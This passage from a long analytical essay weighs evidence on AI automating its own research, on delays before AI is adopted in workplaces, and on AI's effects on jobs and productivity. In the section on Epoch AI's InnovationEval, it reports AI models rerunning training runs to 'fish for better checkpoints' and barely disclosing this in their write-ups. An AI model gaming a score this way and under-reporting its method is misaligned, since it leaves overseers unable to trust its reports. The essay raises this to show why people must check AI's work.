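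Economists have tried to estimate how far research labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Past data are also a poor guide to what would happen if the supply of compute were fixed, because it never has been. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

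### Estimates of r

If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms need about a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability, and that research effort has also roughly tripled each year. Both growth rates are therefore about ln 3, which makes r about 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts r above 1, on the grounds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

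Both estimates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 with the same growth in effort. Another estimate, 1.5-fold a year, would make r about 0.4, but it covers only small models and only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The published figures therefore range from a feedback loop that fades out to one that keeps accelerating.

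Even with r at 1, the outcome depends on how much improvements in AI speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between a model of February 2025 and Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold.

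In the simple model, 9% corresponds to an s of about 0.6. If r were 1 and a company stopped adding people and chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. This is the best quantitative support for the view that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. However, the authors think the gain per point has been increasing, and if efficiency rises tenfold a year, the threshold drops to about 7%, which even the 9% estimate exceeds.

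### What self-improvement would and wouldn't bring

Narayanan's main argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on r. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote of July 2026, he accepts that companies may achieve self-improvement, perhaps within a year, but denies that humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence would follow from it. He calls these "four different dimensions of progress", none of which implies any of the others. He compares AI researchers to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands while they are far away but need separate names as they get close.

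Narayanan points out that a company announcing a self-improving AI could mean several things. It could mean that a language model had suggested a long list of changes to a training process, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the routine practice of trying out different training settings. It could also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it. He expects something closer to the first, with large gains in speed and efficiency, because those are easy to verify.

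Humanlike AI would also need creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. Narayanan hypothesizes that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on it can help, and that current AI systems can't do this. He treats economic change and superintelligence as separate dimensions because economic change depends on slow adoption, and superintelligence would face outside limits such as clinical trials.

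Narayanan is right that self-improvement doesn't logically imply superintelligence. An AI could cut the cost of training by 90% without becoming any more creative. This refutes the claim that superintelligence follows automatically from self-improvement. But self-improvement could still make superintelligence more likely, as heavy rain makes a flood more likely without guaranteeing one, and the argument doesn't establish how likely.

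In 2025, the AI Futures Project team expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. The loop would end with models so capable that the claims in "AI as Normal Technology" about what AI can't do would no longer apply. Among other things, AI researchers would make AI learn faster from experience. Slow adoption would matter little at this stage, because AI companies face little regulation and start using their own models at once. The team suggests that a superintelligence could later help with the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

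Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual increase in automation rather than a single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project team replies that its own forecast has no sudden jumps either, only a curve that becomes very steep. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

Even complete success in the laboratory would leave some limits, such as the chaos of the weather. The limits most likely to be overcome are those that come from how today's AI learns. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of easily checked tasks than in all tasks at once. But they note that a narrow system pursuing better benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning while in use. That is close to the ability Narayanan thinks is missing. How few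 examples an algorithm needs is also fairly easy to measure, so his distinction between verifiable and unverifiable tasks doesn't rule out this discovery.

### AI working as a researcher

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the kind of judgment that proponents of the modest-impact view consider hard to automate. It used the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent (an AI system that works through a long task by itself) had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra credits for chips and web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The advantage of these "shadow evaluations" is that the answers aren't online and the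 graders have spent months on the same question.

The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed research directions much like the human authors' but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

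Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their well-known position could have influenced the research, and they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it. The agents had six days, while the original authors spent months, and the team didn't test how well a person would do in six days. Still, the agents stopped with time and money left, so a shortage of either can't explain much of the result.

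Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave its agents a more measurable goal in InnovationEval, where an agent must invent a method that matches one from a recent paper it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In this first round, the method to match was one that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement in the human paper, but its method slowed training down. At equal training time, and leaving out a trick described below, the figure was 15%.

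Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up. People would therefore have to check all such work closely, which would take up some of the time that automation saves.

InnovationEval complicates Narayanan's explanation, because the agents had a score to improve and still did badly. A lack of ideas wasn't the only problem, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which Epoch AI tested later, also failed to match the human paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. However, Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done, and this round covered only one human invention.

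Agents have done somewhat better at making small improvements to existing code, as METR found when it tested them on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that people now spend about $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the same money. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

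### Progress inside the companies

Agents look much more useful when they work on parts of a project for human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks unaided. The success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher's agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

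Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. People at OpenAI still do most of the work that requires judgment, but a smaller share of it than before.

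These figures describe how much AI does, not how fast the company's models improve. METR examined the rate of improvement at Anthropic by working with internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models have gained on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

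This is the best evidence so far that the loop already matters, but outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi takes the result very seriously in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but he concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

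OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change of pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 17% higher, but the two rates come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the gap may not reflect a real acceleration.

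The biggest change came in pretraining. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Losses began to fall much faster in 2026.

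AI as a whole may not have sped up as sharply as pretraining. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from later stages of training. The acceleration therefore followed an unusually slow period for pretraining. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But he also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, and he thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

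If a shortage of compute were about to stop AI from speeding up its own development, a company should have been able to accelerate only by expanding its training runs faster. METR found that this doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which weakens the argument that progress must wait for bigger training runs. The finding does less to weaken the argument that progress is limited by the compute available for experiments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the supply of compute had also grown. Compute could also become a more important constraint at OpenAI as other bottlenecks diminish.

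### Why slow and fast readings can both be true

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam interprets the company data as evidence of slow progress. Benchmark extrapolations suggested that AI would soon handle tasks that take people months or years, but in real work at OpenAI and Google it reliably handles much shorter ones, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. METR's study of Anthropic supports the view that progress is fast. Even if Naam is right, an AI that is a poor independent researcher can still make a company's human researchers much faster.

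Suppose a project has ten steps and one failure ruins it. An agent that completes each step with a probability of 79%, OpenAI's figure for its agents' best type of work, would finish about one project in ten. At 46% a step, it would finish about one in 2,400. A person who checks each step and repairs the failures can still save a lot of time by using the agent, so the same agent could fail a shadow evaluation and still be worth $2,400 a day to that person.

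Saving time on individual tasks also speeds up a company's overall progress by a smaller factor. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. Even if they were right about the tasks they had in mind, a twelvefold speed-up in 55% of the work would only double the overall pace. Code output overstates progress too. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this only that researchers' total output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with this analysis.

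The index METR used at Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI should improve first. Research on AI models could speed up a lot there without AI improving as quickly at running a company or choosing a research question. An earlier acceleration followed this pattern. When models that reason step by step appeared, Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change, perhaps because companies hadn't focused their training on such conditions.

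Finally, a real acceleration may not last. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The harvest speeds up at first and then slows, unless the robot grows taller. Some improvements also have a known maximum. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of one that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it said it had no confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

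## The delay between a new capability and its use

However fast AI research goes, a better model changes little outside the laboratory until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change mainly on the delay before that happens.

### From a model to a reorganized workplace

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the path from a new capability to its economic effects into four stages.

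| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Research, data and compute | More capable models | Slow experiments and scarce judgment |
| Products | Capable models | Tools that people can use, such as coding agents | Unreliability, knowledge that nobody has written down, data that firms won't share |
| Early adoption | Products | People and teams with new working habits | Learning what a tool does well and where it fails |
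| Adaptation | The experience of early users | Reorganized firms, new kinds of training, changed laws | Trial and error in each industry, and politics |

Programmers have gone through the first three stages. Better models made coding agents possible, and many early users tried "vibe coding", in which a person tells the agent what to build and doesn't review the code. They found that this was a poor way to produce serious software and learned to supervise the agents more closely. Narayanan says that adaptation takes decades and has barely begun, even in programming. He speculates that each team might eventually have its own custom software, perhaps written in-house, so that software companies matter much less.

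A model that does well in testing can still fail in use. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records that helps identify the patients with sepsis, but on a ward it comes too late to be a useful warning. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that mistakes like this explain why institutions are so cautious about using AI for consequential decisions. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

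The stages also overlap. Developers improve a product by watching people use it, but where mistakes are serious, they can't let many people use it until it has improved. This makes each round of improvement slow, even if a laboratory could train a new model quickly.

### How long factories took to electrify

Narayanan's main historical example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. According to Narayanan, replacing only the steam engine with electric power "did not work". The gains came when owners put power wherever they needed it, arranged the factory around the assembly line, and changed how they trained and hired workers. He says these changes took 40 years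 to develop.

The dates mostly support him. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. In 1900, steam still provided around 80% of the power for machinery. Electricity had overtaken it by 1920 and reached about 78% in 1929. Output per hour of factory work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards, and Devine's figures imply about 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Big productivity gains therefore arrived nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, though electrification may not account for all of them.

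But those 40 years include a long period in which electricity wasn't yet good enough. Before 1885, most electric motors had less than one horsepower. In 1891, steam was still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power. So much of the early delay belongs to the first two stages, methods and products. According to David (1990), the economic historian whose work made the electric factory a standard example, electric motors drove about 5% of factory machinery in 1900 and half of it roughly two decades later. If AI's delay began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a 40-year delay would end in 2062 and a 20-year delay in 2042. Narayanan's own forecast of "a couple of decades" fits the shorter delay better.

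Devine's history also suggests that simple replacement worked better than Narayanan says. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The owners could now run the mill on power from a dam far upriver without rearranging the factory floor. Some older plants kept such systems until the 1960s. A company that adds AI to its existing routines may likewise get a real but limited benefit long before anyone works out how to reorganize around it.

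Economic historians have disagreed about how far the pattern extends. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends David's parallel between electricity and computers against skeptics who think the two have little in common. The clearest difference with AI is that an office can use it through the computers it already has, whereas electrification needed power stations, wiring, motors and often new buildings. The delay from installing equipment should therefore be much shorter for office work, but it's less clear that people will learn to organize the work any faster.

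### Why 70% accuracy can mean two different things

Unreliability is one of the main obstacles at the product stage. Narayanan imagines two agents that each complete 70% of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70%, while the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

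Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by repeating each task. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The first agent gets a perfect 1, because its *p* is always 1 or 0. The second, whose *p* is 0.7, gets 0.16. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both agents 70%.

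The second agent can be better when a computer can check the result, because the company can let it try again. If the failures are independent, five attempts would produce at least one success 99.8% of the time, while the first agent would stay at 70% however many times it tried. Inconsistency is therefore a much smaller problem in writing code with good automatic tests than in issuing refunds, where the first attempt moves money.

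The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. It excluded 24 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because they contained errors. Agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions, and the team then varied the conditions. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

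| Dimension | What the team tested | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts had the same result, steps and cost | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Whether the agent coped with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its success | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were | 0.77–1.00 |

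Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The team concludes that reliability improved only slightly during 24 months of rapid progress in capability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models it tested, were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

These two ranges are not directly comparable, because the reliability score has no natural zero. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for getting the same outcome each time, better than most of the others, because failing every time counts as consistent. Progress has also been uneven across the components of the average. About three quarters of the gap between the lowest and highest overall scores comes from predictability, where newer models have become much better at estimating how often they succeed. They are still poor at telling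 which tasks they got wrong. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on a measure of this, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also had to correct their formula for consistent outcomes. *New Paper*, an earlier summary, reported scores from 30% to 75%, but the formula had given a zero to every task on which the five attempts didn't all have the same result. In the final version, which also covers newer models, scores range from 55% to 87%. An agent would get a consistency score of 85% if all five attempts had the same result on about three quarters of the tasks and one attempt differed on each of the rest. That is still a problem for an airline, but a much smaller one than the first version suggested.

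The study has other limits. It used only one agent program for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. It didn't test people on the same tasks, so it can't show how far the agents fall short of the staff they might replace. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to. They think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they more or less admit that they are guessing when they treat each step as equally hard. They also think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. For an airline that handles 10,000 requests a day, 99% accuracy means 100 mistakes a day, and 99.999% means one every ten days.

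If this view is right, AI agents will help people long before they replace them. A programmer who reads an agent's code before using it can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in an unsupervised system. Narayanan says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and working without supervision.

### Software engineering as a test

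Software should be one of the easiest fields for AI to change. Agents are unusually good at it, few regulations stand in the way, and programmers like new tools. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* reports Newport's survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, divides software engineering into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means finding out what users need and specifying what to build. Executing means designing and writing the program. Delivering means testing it, fitting it into other systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. AI has greatly reduced the work of executing, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deciding and delivering are hard to automate for reasons that better models alone won't remove.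 They expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over routine ones, and they think customers will still want a person to be accountable.

The best evidence for this is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. These numbers are consistent if the work that AI sped up eightfold had taken about a quarter of developers' time. In earlier studies, developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. However, lines of code are a poor measure of work, since agents can write more code than a task needs, and a release might now contain more than it used to.

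Supervision also takes time. In a collection of coding sessions from open-source developers, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' saved changes. Code that people accepted with little review introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

Some projects from 2026 are much harder to reconcile with a slow, human-paced process. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took the roughly 535,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and moved them to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of this with support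 from a team, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Rewriting an existing program is close to the best case for AI. The old program already settles most of what the new one should do, so people have little left to decide, and they can test the new program by comparing its behavior with the old one's. The two projects therefore fit the division into deciding, executing and delivering, but they are much weaker evidence about inventing a product that nobody has specified. Google's claim in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900 illustrates the difference. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't said how many attempts were needed to write it.

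But the rewrites do weaken the claim about delivery. Narayanan thinks engineers must understand their code deeply enough to be accountable for it. The engineer on Bun would have had to read about 50 lines a minute for 16 hours a day to get through 535,000 lines in 11 days. He must have relied on tests and on other checks by AI for much of the code. If such programs work well for years, companies will have good reason to demand less human understanding, at least where they can test the result thoroughly. This exception is significant because replacing old software is a large part of adaptation in banks, governments and many other organizations.

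### How fast people are taking up AI

Surveys that ask whether people use AI at all give far higher numbers than those that ask how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per 40-hour week across all workers.

The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years of its first mass-market version. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. A person who bought a PC probably meant to use it a lot, but many people who have tried ChatGPT use it only occasionally. They think generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by intensity of use. They may be right, but they don't provide comparable hours of use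 for early PC owners. The figures are also more than two years old and predate the rapid spread of coding agents.

Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer who worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong users. In his view, hospitals and courts were bound to be slow to buy prediction software, but doctors and lawyers started using chatbots themselves, often without asking their institutions. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. On this account, the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and general-purpose chatbots spread quickly because people can consult them much as they would an assistant.

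The team also rejects hours as a measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. (Several newspapers suspected in April 2025 that American officials had done this, which the government denied.)

That criticism of measuring influence by time is fair, but high usage among professionals doesn't show that their work has changed much. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan may make fewer mistakes, but still sees patients one at a time in the same clinic. Similarly, the mill in Taftville kept its old arrangement of looms when it switched to a new source of power. Narayanan's four stages allow for very fast early adoption followed by slow adaptation. He also suggests in his keynote that people who have tried AI without much success may know something about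 its limits that the AI industry doesn't.

Companies' layoff plans suggest a gap between adopting AI and adapting work to it. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs whether they have a tested AI system ready to do the work. He says that nine times out of ten they don't and haven't started on one.

The two sides are partly describing different stages. Individual use of AI has spread very fast by the standards of earlier technologies, while organizations seem to be at an early stage of reorganizing around it. The two sides still disagree about how much AI can change the world before organizations adapt. If a few bold users can have large effects by themselves, averages across the workforce won't capture much of what matters. This is clearest for harm, since a criminal can use AI without any organization changing how it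 works.

### What has happened to jobs

Technology companies have attributed large layoffs to AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor found other explanations in every case they examined. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. Snap cut about 1,000 in April after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, its chief executive said none of them had to do with AI. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

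Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to say whether automation contributed to mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Companies may be underreporting, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. A survey of more than 1,000 executives found that 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put in place, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI.

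Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect, because a company can reduce its staff more cheaply by not replacing people who leave. Economists at the US Federal Reserve looked at employment instead, and estimated that jobs for people with coding skills have grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared than they would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer of these jobs than there would otherwise have been. The number of jobs still grew, and the study couldn't count people who had started working for themselves.

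A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger gap across all white-collar work. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

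One would expect hiring to slow if AI were reducing the need for office workers, so the slowdown is some evidence against the view that AI has hardly affected employment, but it can't establish the cause. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have used it to do much of anyone's job. Many companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. To separate the effect of AI from these other causes, researchers would need to compare occupations or companies that were alike except in their use of AI. If AI is responsible, the gap should also grow fastest where AI has improved most.

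Longer trends show that a job can change enormously without disappearing. According to DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, whose work is broader. Narayanan also cites radiologists, whose numbers have grown despite predictions that AI would replace them. His evidence on translators is less settled. In the 2025 essay, he and Kapoor listed translation among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in his 2026 keynote he said that translator employment had been more or less stable.

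Employment is a weak test of how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to increase demand for software, and perhaps for engineers too. If they are right, AI could spread quickly through an industry without reducing its workforce. Employment could therefore stay stable whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, and a fall in employment would be more informative.

### Whether AI could shorten the delay

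The comparison with electricity may fail in one important way, because a sufficiently capable AI might do some of the work of adapting to AI, whereas a motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. Narayanan says that the barriers to adoption won't "be solved in the lab", but some look easier to overcome than others.

Integration is largely a software problem. Connecting an agent to a hospital's records or a bank's accounts means understanding old programs, writing new ones and testing that they work together. The Bun and GitHub projects suggest that AI can already do much of this work where the existing system shows what the new one should do. Access is harder, because someone has to give the agent permission to read and change sensitive data.

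Unwritten knowledge is harder to collect, but an AI agent could interview experienced staff, read old messages and ask about exceptions as they arise, as a new employee does. However, people may not want to explain their jobs to a system that could replace them, and privacy law may restrict what the agent can read. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that organizations will often have to learn separately, because they won't share what they know.

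An AI could propose a hundred ways to reorganize an insurance office, but the company would learn which ones worked only by handling real claims for months. New companies could avoid part of this delay because they have no old routines to replace. Investors are already buying small businesses such as dental and accounting practices in the hope of rebuilding them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this may prove to be hype. If such companies became much cheaper than their rivals, the rivals would have to adapt quickly or lose customers. Even then, a new company would need time to win trust and grow.

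AI can do least about delays caused by laws and accountability. It can draft a regulation in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on it. Even a superintelligent system could speed up that agreement only if it was able to persuade officials and free to try.

Suppose that adaptation would take 20 years without help from AI: eight for integration, then eight for reorganization, then four for changing laws. If AI cut the time for integration by 90%, halved the time for reorganization and left the time for changing laws the same, adaptation would take a little under nine years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could more than halve the delay without removing its slowest parts. A forecast of "decades" could then be wrong even if Narayanan and Kapoor had identified every barrier correctly.

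The delay would shrink much further if AI could pick up new duties as readily as a new employee does. Agents have difficulty telling which tasks they got wrong, which is a serious handicap. If agents overcame it, companies could get much of the benefit before reorganizing.

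## Why extensive automation can still yield modest growth

Slow adoption is one reason to expect modest growth from AI, but output might rise little even if companies automated a large share of their work. AI could make each task only slightly cheaper, or the tasks that people still do could limit total output.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest and best-known estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper published in a journal in 2025. He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital (such as buildings, machines and software).

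Acemoglu's method relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy that a technology affects times the average cost saving there. If baking made up 2% of the economy and a better oven cut its cost by 10%, the country could produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes the inputs he used.

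| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US job tasks that AI might affect | About 20% | A 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania |
| Share of those tasks that companies could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A 2024 study of computer vision |
| Average saving on labor costs | 27% | Early studies of AI tools at work |

On these figures, AI would affect 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of those tasks, so a 27% saving on labor cuts their total cost by about 14.4%. Productivity would then rise by 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn. He has called a gain of 0.5% better than zero but disappointing.

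The 23% is the weakest input. It is based on computer vision, which often required a company to pay for a system that did one narrow job, such as spotting defects on a production line, whereas a rented language model can do many jobs. The 20% is out of date because it reflects what language models could do in 2023, before agents could work on a software project for hours. The 27% comes mostly from tools that helped people with a task, and the saving can be much larger when an agent does most of the work, as in GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software.

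Usage data also suggest that 4.6% of tasks is too low an estimate for a decade. By the upper estimate, Americans used generative AI for 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024, already about three quarters of that figure, though not all of this use saves money.

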